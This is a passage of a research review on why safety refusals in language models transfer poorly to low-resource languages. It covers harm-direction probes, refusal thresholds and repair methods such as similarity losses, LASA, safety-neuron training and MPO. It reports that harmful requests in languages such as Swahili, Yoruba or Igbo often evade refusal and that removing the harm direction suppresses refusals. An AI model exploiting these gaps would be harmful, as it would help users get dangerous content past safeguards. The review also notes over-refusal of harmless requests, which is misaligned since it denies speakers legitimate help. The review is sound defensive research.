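
### Ranking requests and refusing them

Suppose a model gives each request a harmfulness score, which is how far its activations lie along a direction from harmless to harmful, and refuses if the score is above a threshold. Real models are messier, but the simplification separates the two failures. Here are invented scores for four harmful and four harmless requests in three languages, with a threshold of 4.5:

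| Language | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | AUC | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9, 8, 7, 5 | 6, 3, 2, 1 | 0.94 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| A | 5, 4, 3, 1 | 2, −1, −2, −3 | 0.94 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| B | 4, 1, 0, −3 | 3, 2, −1, −2 | 0.50 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. In English, the harmful request scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 15/16, or 0.94.

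Every score in language A is 4 points lower than in English. The order is the same, so the AUC is too, but three of the four harmful requests fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would restore the English result. In language B, the harmful and harmless scores are mixed together, and the lower threshold would make the model refuse two harmful requests and two harmless ones.

AUC therefore measures ranking and does not depend on the threshold. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), a study of internal harmfulness scores, tests thresholds separately by comparing one carried over from the original data with one refitted to the new data.

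Several measures of internal similarity also don't capture where a language's activations lie relative to the threshold. CKA subtracts each language's average activation before comparing languages, and a refusal direction is the difference between two average activations. Shifting all of a language's activations by the same amount therefore changes neither the CKA score nor the refusal direction, even if the shift puts every harmful request below the threshold.

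### Harm scores in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues looked for this kind of shift in three models. They extended the translated requests of Wang and colleagues to 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests in each, and found these refusal rates for the harmful ones (%):

| Model | 10 high-resource languages | 7 medium-resource | 6 low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
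| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 |

They then computed one harm direction per model by pooling the ten high-resource languages. They took it from the layer where removing it reduced refusals most, which was layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. Removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests in the high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama, so the direction influences refusal.

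The same direction also separated harmful from harmless requests in the other 13 languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above 0.5 in all of them, including those in which the model rarely refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores. When Aziz and colleagues added some of the direction to the activations, many refusals returned, though low-resource languages needed a larger amount.

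Aziz and colleagues conclude that when models fail to refuse harmful requests in some languages, their internal representations usually already contain a signal that the request is harmful, but the models don't act on it. Wang and colleagues had blamed poor separation between harmful and harmless requests in those representations.

Refusals of harmless requests rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to 9.8% in low-resource ones. This doesn't fit a simple downward shift, which should make them rarer too. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so most of its refusals there probably had little to do with harm. The automatic judge counted any reply that clearly declined the request as a refusal, which could include replies where the model declined because it couldn't handle the language.

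### Repairing the threshold

If the harm signal is present but too low, a few examples in the target language should be enough to correct it. Aziz and colleagues tested this without changing the model's weights. They trained a small classifier on the high-resource languages, using only the ten dimensions spanned by those languages' harm directions. They then calibrated its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. They added the pooled harm direction to the model's activations when the classifier labelled a request harmful, and removed it when the classifier labelled the request harmless.

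These are the averages over the six low-resource languages:

| Model | Harmful refused, before → after (%) | Share of headroom closed | Harmless refused, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3 → 90.8 | 0.69 | 10.1 → 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8 → 62.7 | 0.48 | 13.5 → 20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5 → 48.0 | 0.23 | 5.9 → 6.5 |

This is a large improvement for 64 examples per language. Refusals also rose by 44 to 74 points on requests that native speakers had written or edited in five varieties of Indonesian and related languages, so machine translation is unlikely to explain the effect.

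After the repair, the low-resource average was still only 67.2%, compared with 87.9% for high-resource languages. Without the target-language examples, the repair lowered Llama's refusal rate from 32.5% to 24.3%, so a threshold from high-resource languages can be badly wrong for other languages.

Even with the direction added, Gemma and Qwen still failed to refuse some harmful requests, but for different reasons. In Gemma, the classifier had missed the harm in 94% of these requests. In Qwen, the classifier had labelled 68% of them harmful. Amharic in Qwen is the extreme case. The classifier correctly labelled 83.6% of the harmful requests, but the model failed to refuse more than half of all harmful requests. A low score can't fully explain this, so some later step between the signal and the refusal must also fail. However, the judge counted garbled replies as non-refusals, so some of these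 replies may have been useless rather than dangerous.

The calibration also tests, on a small scale, whether linguistic distance matters. Aziz and colleagues calibrated the classifier on one low-resource language, then tested it on the same language and on others. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of harmful requests it catches with the share of flagged requests that are harmful. In Gemma, the average F1 was 0.91 whether or not the two languages were the same. In Llama, it fell from 0.80 for the same language to 0.63 for a different one. Neither language family nor script explained which pairs worked well, and results for Swahili and Yoruba, both Niger–Congo languages, varied considerably between models. Six languages are too few to rule out an effect of ancestry, but any such effect can't be both strong and consistent.

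### Harmless requests that look harmful

The high AUCs may partly reflect an easy test, because the harmful and harmless requests also differ in topic and style.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, made the test harder. They trained probes on English requests in Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, then tested the probes in nine other languages. One version used general instructions as the harmless requests. The other used XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless requests sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. (The paper at one point describes XSTest's harmful half as safe too, but this appears to be a slip.) Some of the AUCs were:

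| Language | Qwen, general instructions | Qwen, look-alikes | Aya, general instructions | Aya, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The English probe does only slightly better than chance in Amharic when the test includes look-alikes. Request length alone gave an AUC of 0.69 on the easier version of the test and 0.53 on the harder one, so superficial cues help on the easier version.

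Balani and Panda show that the English probe stops working in low-resource languages. They conclude that the harm representation itself degrades, but their results don't establish this. The model might still represent harm in Amharic along another direction, and only a probe trained on Amharic could show whether it does.

Poor translation is another possible cause. Balani and Panda used a small translation model, and a look-alike is harmless only if the translation keeps the exact sense of a few words. They checked the translations by translating them back into English. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese requests came back about equally close to the originals, yet Qwen's AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. This is good evidence that poor translation in general isn't the cause, but their measure counts overlapping characters and could easily miss a mistranslation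 of the one word that makes a request harmless.

Resource level predicted the size of the fall even after adjusting for translation quality, but it was no longer a significant predictor after also adjusting for how many tokens each model uses per word. With nine languages, the effects of resource level and tokens per word are hard to tell apart.

Harm probes are poor at distinguishing harmful requests from closely matched harmless ones, even when language is not a factor. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in a similar form. According to Balani and Panda, probes with AUCs above 0.99 on separate collections scored only 0.59 to 0.69 on these pairs. The near-perfect English result on XSTest may be higher because Balani and Panda trained and tested the English probe on the same benchmark, whereas Schwarz fitted the probes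 on other data. A high AUC therefore shows that activations contain something correlated with harm, but does not establish that the model recognises harm.

### Where the harm signal itself breaks down

*Minionese* comes closer to testing whether models internally represent harmfulness in each language at all. The researchers paired each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless version, made by replacing the harmful phrases and keeping the structure and length. They translated the pairs into 18 languages and trained a separate probe in each, so the probes didn't depend on the English direction. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

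The AUC was at least 0.85 in the 13 languages of the upper three resource groups. These include Swahili, in which the signal was readable but Qwen still failed to refuse 96% of the harmful requests.

In the lowest group, by contrast, the AUC for Yoruba and Zulu fell close to 0.5 in the late layers of all three models, and the silhouette score for Guaraní was around zero or negative at every layer. Changing the threshold therefore could not separate harmful from harmless prompts in these languages.

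Comparing these results with Balani and Panda's helps explain those for Swahili. In Qwen and Aya, the English probe reached only 0.79 and 0.77 on Swahili look-alikes, while a Swahili probe reached at least 0.85 on the matched pairs. The comparison is rough because the requests differ, but it suggests that some of the harm information in Swahili lies along directions the models don't use for English. This would fit Doshi and colleagues' finding that, in invented languages, a probe from one language worked in another only if the training text mixed the two.

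The AUCs in *Minionese* may still overstate how well the models understand the requests. Each pair differs only in the replaced phrases, so a probe can succeed by detecting individual harmful words. The AUC was already high in early layers, where a model has done little to interpret the sentence as a whole.

A strong harm signal didn't reliably come with a strong refusal signal. The harm signal was measured at the end of the request, and the refusal signal just before the reply. Across languages, the correlation between the two was 0.53 in Qwen, but −0.68 in Llama and −0.79 in Aya. In Llama and Aya, then, languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal.

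Small models often misunderstand requests in low-resource languages, but this is less likely to explain failures in larger models. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested whether four commercial models would fetch web pages when given their addresses. When the request was simply to summarise a harmless page, the models fetched it about 95% of the time in both English and Igbo. When the request was harmful, they fetched the page 39.1% of the time in English and 73.3% in Igbo. The models evidently understood enough Igbo to follow simple instructions, but they distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones much less than they did in English. Without access to the models' activations, we can't tell whether they failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and failed to refuse.

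### How can a nearly perpendicular signal be readable?

The high AUCs seem to conflict with the finding that low-resource harm directions are almost at right angles to the English one. Oppong and colleagues found cosines between −0.15 and 0.15 in 11 of the 12 cases they tested. If the Swahili harm direction is nearly perpendicular to the English one, a direction from high-resource languages shouldn't be able to detect harm in Swahili.

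A small cosine can still be well above chance in thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.1 is about six times that.

It can also carry a lot of information. Let $D$ be the total distance by which harm shifts the activations in the target language, measured in standard deviations of the scores within each group, and let $c$ be the cosine with the reference direction. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups,

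$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{cD}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The distance $D$ can be large because small shifts add up over many dimensions. A shift of 0.31 standard deviations in each of 4,096 dimensions gives a total of 20. With a cosine of just 0.1, two of those 20 standard deviations lie along the reference direction, and the AUC is 0.92.

The same calculation explains why the model doesn't refuse. The harmful requests moved only two standard deviations towards the threshold, but would have moved 20 with a cosine of 1. A low cosine can therefore produce a good ranking but very few refusals, as Aziz and colleagues observed.

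There are two limits to this explanation. Real activations vary mostly along a much smaller number of directions. If only 100 mattered, unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of 0.1, and that value would no longer be evidence of a shared signal. And a small *positive* cosine can explain a high AUC, but a negative one can't, because harmful requests would then score lower than harmless ones on average. Oppong and colleagues found slightly negative cosines for Swahili and Amharic in Qwen, where Aziz and colleagues found AUCs well above 0.5. Something else must differ between the studies:

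| Study | Harmless requests | Reference direction | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Same general instructions in every language | Difference of averages, pooled over ten languages | 10, 15 or 20, depending on the model |
| Ivanova | Same general instructions in every language | Difference of averages, English | 30 |
| Oppong and colleagues | Different collections in different languages | Difference of averages, English | 16 |
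| Balani and Panda | General instructions or look-alikes | English probe | 13 or 23 in Qwen, 3 or 20 in Aya |
| *Minionese* | Matched pairs | Separate probe in each language | All |

The choice of layer can't explain the disagreement about Qwen, because Aziz and colleagues and Oppong and colleagues used adjacent layers, 15 and 16 respectively. Ivanova's results for Bashkir suggest that the choice could matter elsewhere.

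The harmless requests are the most likely cause, because Oppong and colleagues drew them from unrelated collections, which can hide a shared signal. The reference direction probably contributes too, because pooling ten languages averages out features specific to English. Aziz and colleagues found that, in Qwen and Gemma, removing the pooled direction reduced refusals more than removing the English one.

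The angle between two languages' harm directions also depends on how researchers find those directions. In *Minionese*, the directions for the lowest-resource languages were about 85 to 90 degrees from the English one, but even those for well-protected languages such as German and Spanish were 40 to 65 degrees away. Wang and colleagues found nearly parallel directions among such languages, partly in the same models. They subtracted averages, whereas *Minionese* used the weights of trained probes. With 770 requests and thousands of dimensions, many directions separate harmful from harmless requests equally well, so the one a probe learns is partly arbitrary. Angles between probes therefore tend to make languages look less alike than they are.

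It is still unclear why Swahili's harm direction is fairly close to the English one in Llama but unrelated to it in Qwen, or why Qwen so often fails to refuse in Amharic even with the harm direction added.

### Similarity, separation or position?

General similarity has the weakest case of the three candidates for predicting transfer. It is measured on ordinary sentences, which have little to do with harm, and the usual measures don't detect a shift that puts every harmful request below the threshold.

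Separation is a better predictor, because a model can't refuse only the harmful requests in a language if its representations don't distinguish them from harmless ones. Low separation is a good warning sign in Guaraní, but Qwen's results in Swahili show that high separation doesn't guarantee safety. Measuring separation would therefore probably identify the languages where safety is worst but miss many where it is less severely lacking.

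The best candidate for predicting whether safety training transfers to a language is where harmful requests fall relative to the model's refusal threshold. This position can differ between languages even when the model separates harmful from harmless requests equally well in each, and moving the internal representations of requests along the harm direction restored many refusals. Some training methods already target a related quantity, the gap between a model's safety margins in English and in other languages.

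A forecast has to come before safety training, when the model has no reliable refusal threshold. In a finished model, measuring where requests fall relative to the threshold is close to measuring refusal itself. One substitute would be to choose a cut-off before training that separates harmful from harmless requests in the source language, then calculate the share of harmful requests in the target language that lie above it. In the invented example, a cut-off of 4.5 gives 100% for English, 25% for language A and 0% for language B. This would work only if safety training ends up using roughly the same direction. It would also be too optimistic for cases like Amharic in Qwen, where a strong enough signal still doesn't produce a refusal.

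## Does bringing languages closer inside the model make safety transfer?

The amount of training text in a language may affect both how similarly a model represents it to English and how well English safety training works in it, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that similarity causes transfer. Changing the similarity directly is a better test. If researchers make a model represent Swahili more like English, and English safety training then works better in Swahili, the similarity probably helped.

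Several recent safety methods do something like bringing languages closer inside the model, but their developers designed them to make models safer, not to test whether this closeness makes safety transfer. Most train on harmful requests in the target languages, which could increase refusals in those languages without any transfer. A method can also reduce compliance with harmful requests by making the model refuse everything or by making it worse at understanding a language. The most useful results therefore come from experiments that test languages left out of the training, include a comparison model trained on the same data, and check responses to harmless requests.

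### Pulling translations together

Bu, Liu and colleagues come closest to such an experiment in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with DPO on 2,835 English safety examples. For a second version of each model, they added a loss that pulls together the activations for translations of the same request. This loss needs translated requests but no replies in other languages.

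They took the activations at the last token of the request in the final layer, passed them through a small linear map and scaled each result to length 1. The vectors for one request in $m$ languages form the columns of a matrix, whose singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ measure how far the columns spread along independent directions. If all the vectors point the same way, only $\sigma_1$ is above zero. The loss for each request is

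$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\sigma_1/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{\sigma_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss presses the vectors together. For two languages with a cosine of $c$, the singular values are $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$. With $\tau = 0.2$, the loss is 0.69 at a cosine of 0, 0.07 at 0.5 and 0.001 at 1.

The translated requests covered nine languages, including Swahili, Urdu and Kurdish. Bu and colleagues then tested five other languages on the 315 requests that Deng and colleagues had collected. The rates of unsafe replies (%) were:

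| Left-out language | Qwen, before | Qwen, English DPO | Qwen, DPO + similarity | Gemma, before | Gemma, English DPO | Gemma, DPO + similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 5.7 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Italian | 9.5 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Javanese | 10.2 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Thai | 8.3 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Vietnamese | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

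English-only DPO closed 55% of the average headroom in Qwen and 32% in Gemma. With the similarity loss, it closed 94% and 91%. Neither version had any safety training in these five languages, so this is probably the best evidence that similarity helps safety transfer.

The similarity loss also helped more when Bu and colleagues combined it with DPO than with SFT, which on its own had made the models less safe. We would expect this difference if the loss transfers whatever the model has learnt in English to other languages.

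The evidence still has gaps. Replies in the five languages were fairly safe from the start, and a rate of 0.6% is only two unsafe replies. The version with the similarity loss was also trained on about three times as much text, including harmful requests in nine more languages, and that variety could itself improve safety in a new language. Bu and colleagues measured similarity only among the ten training languages, so it is unclear whether the left-out languages moved closer to English. Adding the loss also cut Qwen's unsafe rate in English from 2.9% to 0.6%, which suggests it made the model more cautious in general.

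### Refusal or loss of comprehension?

The gains were much larger in the languages that the similarity loss covered. On a second test, 7.2% of Qwen's replies in Swahili were safe after English DPO, compared with 92.8% with the similarity loss.

Some of these replies are safe because the model failed to understand the request. Bu and colleagues report that the model often answered requests in low-resource languages in English, and blocked requests because it was unsure what they meant. In their Swahili example, it asked the user to rephrase the question in English or another language. A Swahili speaker with a harmless question might well get the same reply.

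The starting rates are doubtful for a similar reason. After English DPO, only 7.2% of Qwen's Swahili replies counted as safe on the second test, yet only 25.1% counted as unsafe on the 315 requests. The two tests used different requests and different scoring. The judge for the 315 requests had a separate category for irrelevant or nonsensical replies, while the other judge gave marks out of ten, partly for following instructions. If many of the Swahili replies were nonsense, both results could be correct, and part of the apparent gain would come from replacing nonsense with polite English.

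The study did not measure whether the models refused harmless requests. It did test them on multiple-choice general knowledge questions in 14 languages, which a model that refused everything would have failed. Compared with English DPO alone, adding the similarity loss lowered Qwen's average score from 54.6% to 52.7% and raised Gemma's from 49.3% to 54.6%. The models therefore did not refuse everything, but they could still have refused harmless requests that, unlike exam questions, sound dangerous.

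The similarity loss alone does not prevent over-refusal. It compares only translations of the same request, so it would also reach its minimum if every request, harmful or harmless, had the same vector.

Bu and colleagues also corrupted 30% of the translated sentences by cutting them short or inserting irrelevant text. The share of safe replies stayed at about 96%, while the average general-knowledge score fell from 52.7% to 45.8%. If safety had transferred because the model matched meanings more precisely, the corrupted translations should have weakened it. The model may have learnt something cruder, such as treating any text in these languages like the requests it refuses in English. Most of the text was still intact, though, so pairing each request with the translation of a different request would be a better control.

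Higher similarity did not always make a model safer. Bu and colleagues also tested SDRRL, which trains a model on its own English answers and their translations. It made Qwen's activations more similar across languages, though unevenly. The unsafe rate in the left-out languages went from 8.1% to 8.4%. This is weak evidence against the idea that similarity causes safety to transfer, because the training also cut Qwen's English general-knowledge score from 76.4% to 31.6%, and that damage could have hidden a benefit.

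### Training where the languages already meet

In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) left the similarity between languages as it was and based safety training on the layer where requests cluster most strongly by meaning relative to language. To find this layer, they calculated one silhouette score with requests grouped by meaning and another with requests grouped by language, then chose the layer where the first exceeded the second by the most. This was layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

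They trained a small classifier on that layer to recognise harmful requests in English, Chinese and Korean. Then they trained the model to use the classifier's output with KTO, a preference method that learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of from compared pairs. If the classifier flags a request, the model receives a short written notice that the request is harmful and that it should refuse.

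The comparison models had safety training in the same three languages but no classifier. These are the shares of headroom closed in Qwen for the seven left-out languages, after adding up the unsafe rates from two tests:

| Language | Family | KTO alone | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Indo-European | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Vietnamese | Austroasiatic | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Arabic | Afro-Asiatic | 0.70 | 0.83 |
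| Thai | Kra–Dai | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Javanese | Austronesian | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Bengali | Indo-European | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Swahili | Niger–Congo | 0.08 | 0.73 |

KTO alone barely reduced unsafe replies in Swahili, while LASA worked about as well there as in Bengali. LASA's advantage was smaller in Llama, where the average unsafe rate in the seven languages fell from 25.4% to 5.8% with KTO and to 3.9% with LASA. The Swahili figures are the least certain, because in a check of 200 replies, the automatic judge agreed with humans on 80% of those in Swahili, the lowest of the ten languages.

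Extra safety data in the target languages can't explain LASA's advantage, but the written notice might, since none of the comparison models had one. Yang and colleagues partly address this by moving the classifier to other layers of Llama while keeping the rest of the method the same. The average unsafe rate across all ten languages was 2.8% with the chosen layer and 8.0% with the last layer, which is worse than the 4.4% for KTO alone. Safety training therefore seems to transfer better from a layer where translations have similar activations. But the layers also differ in other ways. The last layer is mainly used to predict the next token, so it might be a poor place to detect harm even within a single language.

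Bu and colleagues found the reverse, with safety improving as they applied their loss to deeper layers. The two results are compatible because LASA's classifier only reads the activations, which works across languages at layers where those activations are already similar. The similarity loss changes the activations, and a change close to the output affects the reply more directly. However, multilingual general knowledge fell when Bu and colleagues aligned the last layer, although it improved when they aligned middle-to-late layers.

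LASA could still depend on the model's competence in a language as much as on similarity. Across the Qwen2.5 models, the classifier was more accurate in Swahili when the model scored higher on a Swahili general-knowledge test. Yang and colleagues report that a curve fits this relationship closely ($R^2 = 0.988$), but the curve has three adjustable parameters and was fitted to only a few model sizes.

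LASA left general ability intact, and average multilingual scores rose slightly in both models. Its results do not include a refusal rate for harmless requests.

### Safety neurons that languages share

Another approach is to find the parts of a model that produce refusals in several languages and strengthen them. Zhang and colleagues looked for such parts in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. For each language, they selected the 3% of neurons whose removal most changed the model's output on harmful requests, then discarded those that mattered equally for ordinary requests. A language's *shared safety neurons* are the remaining neurons that it has in common with English.

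Languages that shared more safety neurons with English had lower unsafe rates. But the number of shared neurons is an imperfect measure of similarity to English, because a language with few safety neurons can't share many. The Jaccard index would correct for this.

Switching off the shared neurons gives better evidence. In Qwen3-8B, this raised the average unsafe rate outside English from 18.1% to 27.6%, while switching off random neurons barely changed it (18.4%). In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 34.3% to 40.7%. Refusals in these languages therefore rely partly on the neurons that produce English refusals. Zhang and colleagues argue that these languages have no safety mechanism of their own. That seems too strong, because switching off all of each language's safety neurons had a much larger effect in Llama, raising the average unsafe rate (with English included) from 30.2% to 67.0%.

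To strengthen the shared mechanism, Zhang and colleagues trained only the English safety neurons, about 0.5% of the weights, on harmful requests and refusals in several languages. The unsafe rate for Bengali in Llama fell from 65.7% to 6.0%. The number of shared neurons also rose. Two control experiments help to separate the possible causes (average unsafe rates in %):

| Neurons trained | Languages in the data | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
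|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10.9 | 19.9 | 31.5 |
| English safety neurons | English only | 23.5 | 21.7 | 11.0 |
| Random neurons | Several | 5.1 | 19.5 | 13.1 |
| English safety neurons | Several | 1.6 | 8.8 | 2.2 |

The choice of neurons clearly matters, since the last row is the best for every model. But training random neurons on the same data achieved more than half of the possible improvement in Gemma and Llama, so much of the improvement there came from the data. The second row tests transfer most directly. If the English safety neurons carried safety to other languages, training them on English alone should have made those languages safer. It did in Llama, but it made little difference in Qwen and more than doubled Gemma's unsafe rate.

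The models' general ability changed little. Gemma's scores on mathematics and general knowledge rose by less than a point, and Qwen's rose or fell by about a point. Zhang and colleagues give example replies to harmless requests but don't report a refusal rate for them.

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, looked for safety neurons in each layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. They found that high-resource languages share many of these neurons, while low-resource languages share few with English or with each other. Amplifying the English safety neurons made the model safer in several languages, but by very different amounts. Liang and colleagues attribute the differences to neuron overlap, though they don't report a correlation between overlap and safety improvement.

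Their remedy is to edit the weights directly, without training. For harmful requests in weaker languages, let $X$ be the inputs to the safety neurons, $W$ the neurons' current weights and $Y$ the activations that the same requests produce in English. The edit $\Delta W$ minimises

$$\|X\,\Delta W-(Y-XW)\|_F^2+\gamma\,\|X_{\text{harmless}}\,\Delta W\|_F^2+\lambda\,\|\Delta W\|_F^2$$

The first term moves the activations towards the English ones. The second limits changes on harmless requests, the third keeps the edit small, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the balance. A further constraint restricts the edit to a small number of independent directions. These are the numbers of unsafe replies to 313 new requests:

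| Language | Llama-3.2-3B, before | After | Qwen2.5-3B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 4 | 61 | 14 |
| Chinese | 9 | 3 | 64 | 4 |
| Vietnamese | 10 | 2 | 64 | 7 |
| Japanese | 79 | 34 | 81 | 15 |
| Bengali | 110 | 65 | 157 | 112 |
| Hebrew | 39 | 46 | 100 | 41 |

In Qwen, the edit removed 77% of the unsafe replies in English but only 29% in Bengali. If it worked by making other languages more like English, it should have helped most in languages far from English. Becoming more like English also can't explain the improvement in English itself, so the edit probably strengthened refusal in general. Hebrew became slightly less safe in both Llama models tested.

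Liang and colleagues call their test zero-shot because the requests were new, but they had found the safety neurons using translated requests in the target languages. The study therefore can't show how the edit works in languages left out entirely. The edit barely changed general ability in most models, but again the researchers did not report how often the models refused harmless requests.

### Margins and rewards

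Two other methods make weaker languages safer by copying a property of English other than its activations.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (2026) measures the margin between harmful and harmless requests in a model's representation space. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this margin was smaller in low-resource languages than in English, and the shortfall correlated strongly with the rate of unsafe replies. The paper's method, SMO, uses the shortfall for each example as a training signal. It reduced unsafe rates in low-resource languages to near zero, and often to zero, while largely preserving general multilingual performance.

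Yoruba's high silhouette scores in the same two models don't necessarily contradict this correlation, because those scores also depend on how compact the groups are. The margin may still depend on the choice of harmless requests, as the AUCs from Balani and Panda did.

SMO's success is evidence that separation within each language plays a causal role, but it is weaker evidence about similarity between languages, because a model could widen the separation in Swahili along a direction unrelated to English. Because unsafe rates are near zero, it is also especially important to test for over-refusal.

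Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, worked with the probabilities of replies instead. For a harmful request $x$, their *reward gap* is

$$G=\frac{1}{|y_s|}\log\pi(y_s\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_u|}\log\pi(y_u\mid x)$$

where $y_s$ is a safe reply, $y_u$ an unsafe one, $|y|$ the length of a reply in tokens and $\pi$ the probability the model gives it. The gap is large if the model strongly prefers the safe reply.

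Across six languages, the rank correlation of the reward gap with the unsafe rate was between −0.89 and −1 in each of three models. But the reward gap is nearly a measure of refusal, so it explains little about why a model's responses in a language are unsafe.

MPO trains the reward gap in each target language to match the gap in English. Llama's unsafe rate in Swahili was 37.8% before training, 37.1% after DPO and 10.8% after MPO. Extra data can't explain MPO's advantage, because Zhao and colleagues used the same 700 examples for every method they compared, 100 in each of seven languages. Average multilingual scores stayed about the same or improved.

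MPO therefore made Swahili safer without an explicit step to bring it closer to English. Aziz and colleagues also increased refusals by recalibrating a threshold, without changing any weights. Making the activations more similar is evidently not the only way to make a weaker language safer.

MPO may have changed similarity anyway. When Bu and colleagues trained Qwen with MPO, activations became more similar across languages, though unevenly. Similarity could therefore partly result from successful safety training.

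MPO also seems to need data in the target language. When Yang and colleagues used MPO to train Qwen on only English, Chinese and Korean data, the unsafe rate in Swahili fell from 56% to 46% on one test and from 86% to 72% on the other. With the same three languages, LASA lowered the rate to 13% and 25%. This suggests that using representations the languages already share helps most when a language has no safety data of its own.

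### Do the gains follow linguistic distance?

The studies with results for individual languages sort them by resource level, and none compares its gains with typological or genealogical distance. A rough comparison is possible from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues left one language at a time out of the training data for Llama. Averaged over two tests, the results were:

| Left-out language | Family | Unsafe before (%) | Unsafe after (%) | Share of headroom closed |
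|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | Indo-European (Germanic) | 23.4 | 3.1 | 0.87 |
| Korean | Koreanic | 30.4 | 5.9 | 0.81 |
| Bengali | Indo-European (Indo-Aryan) | 69.3 | 14.0 | 0.80 |
| Nepali | Indo-European (Indo-Aryan) | 41.3 | 10.3 | 0.75 |
| Thai | Kra–Dai | 16.0 | 5.4 | 0.67 |

Afrikaans, which is closely related to English and uses the same script, gained the most, but Korean, which is unrelated to English, came second. Bengali and Nepali gained slightly less than Korean, even though each had the other in the training data. Any effect of ancestry is therefore small or inconsistent here. The experiment had no control with random neurons, so the gains may come from multilingual safety data in general rather than from the shared neurons.

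The LASA results are more informative because they include a comparison on the same languages, which keeps linguistic distance constant. With KTO alone, the share of headroom closed in Qwen ranged from 0.08 in Swahili to 0.80 in Italian. With LASA, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. Swahili's distance from English may have contributed to its poor result with KTO, but it did not prevent transfer with LASA.

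## What would a fair test of the prediction look like?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures the internal similarity between languages, then trains a model to refuse in many source languages and checks whether similarity predicted the transfer. The closest is *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, in which Krasnodębska and colleagues trained one model separately in each of 12 languages and tested every version in all 12. A better test could keep that design, measure internal similarity before training, and use a more varied set of languages.

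### One base model, many source languages

The experiment should start from a model with no safety training, because Krasnodębska and colleagues may have been restoring a refusal mechanism that Meta had already built. The researchers would first give the model enough ordinary instruction training to answer requests. Then, before any safety training, they would measure and publish every distance they plan to use as a predictor. Ng and colleagues found that how well a linguistic distance predicts transfer depends on how researchers represent it, so anyone who picks the representation after seeing the results can make typology look like a better or worse predictor.

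For each source language, researchers would train two versions of the model, one on safety examples and one on the same number of ordinary instructions in that language. The second version would provide the "before" rate, because a comparison with the original model would mix the effect of safety training with the effect of extra training in Latvian or Thai.

The safety examples should be the same requests and replies, carefully translated into each language. Krasnodębska and colleagues generated the requests separately in each language, so their Latvian data differed from their French data in content and probably in quality. The examples should also include harmless requests with helpful answers, to discourage over-refusal.

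The researchers would then test every version in every language on harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones. The test sets need to be large. If training raises refusals from 50% to 80%, the share of headroom closed is 0.6, with a margin of error of about 0.1 if the test uses 300 requests. With 1,400 requests, the number Krasnodębska and colleagues used, the margin is about half that.

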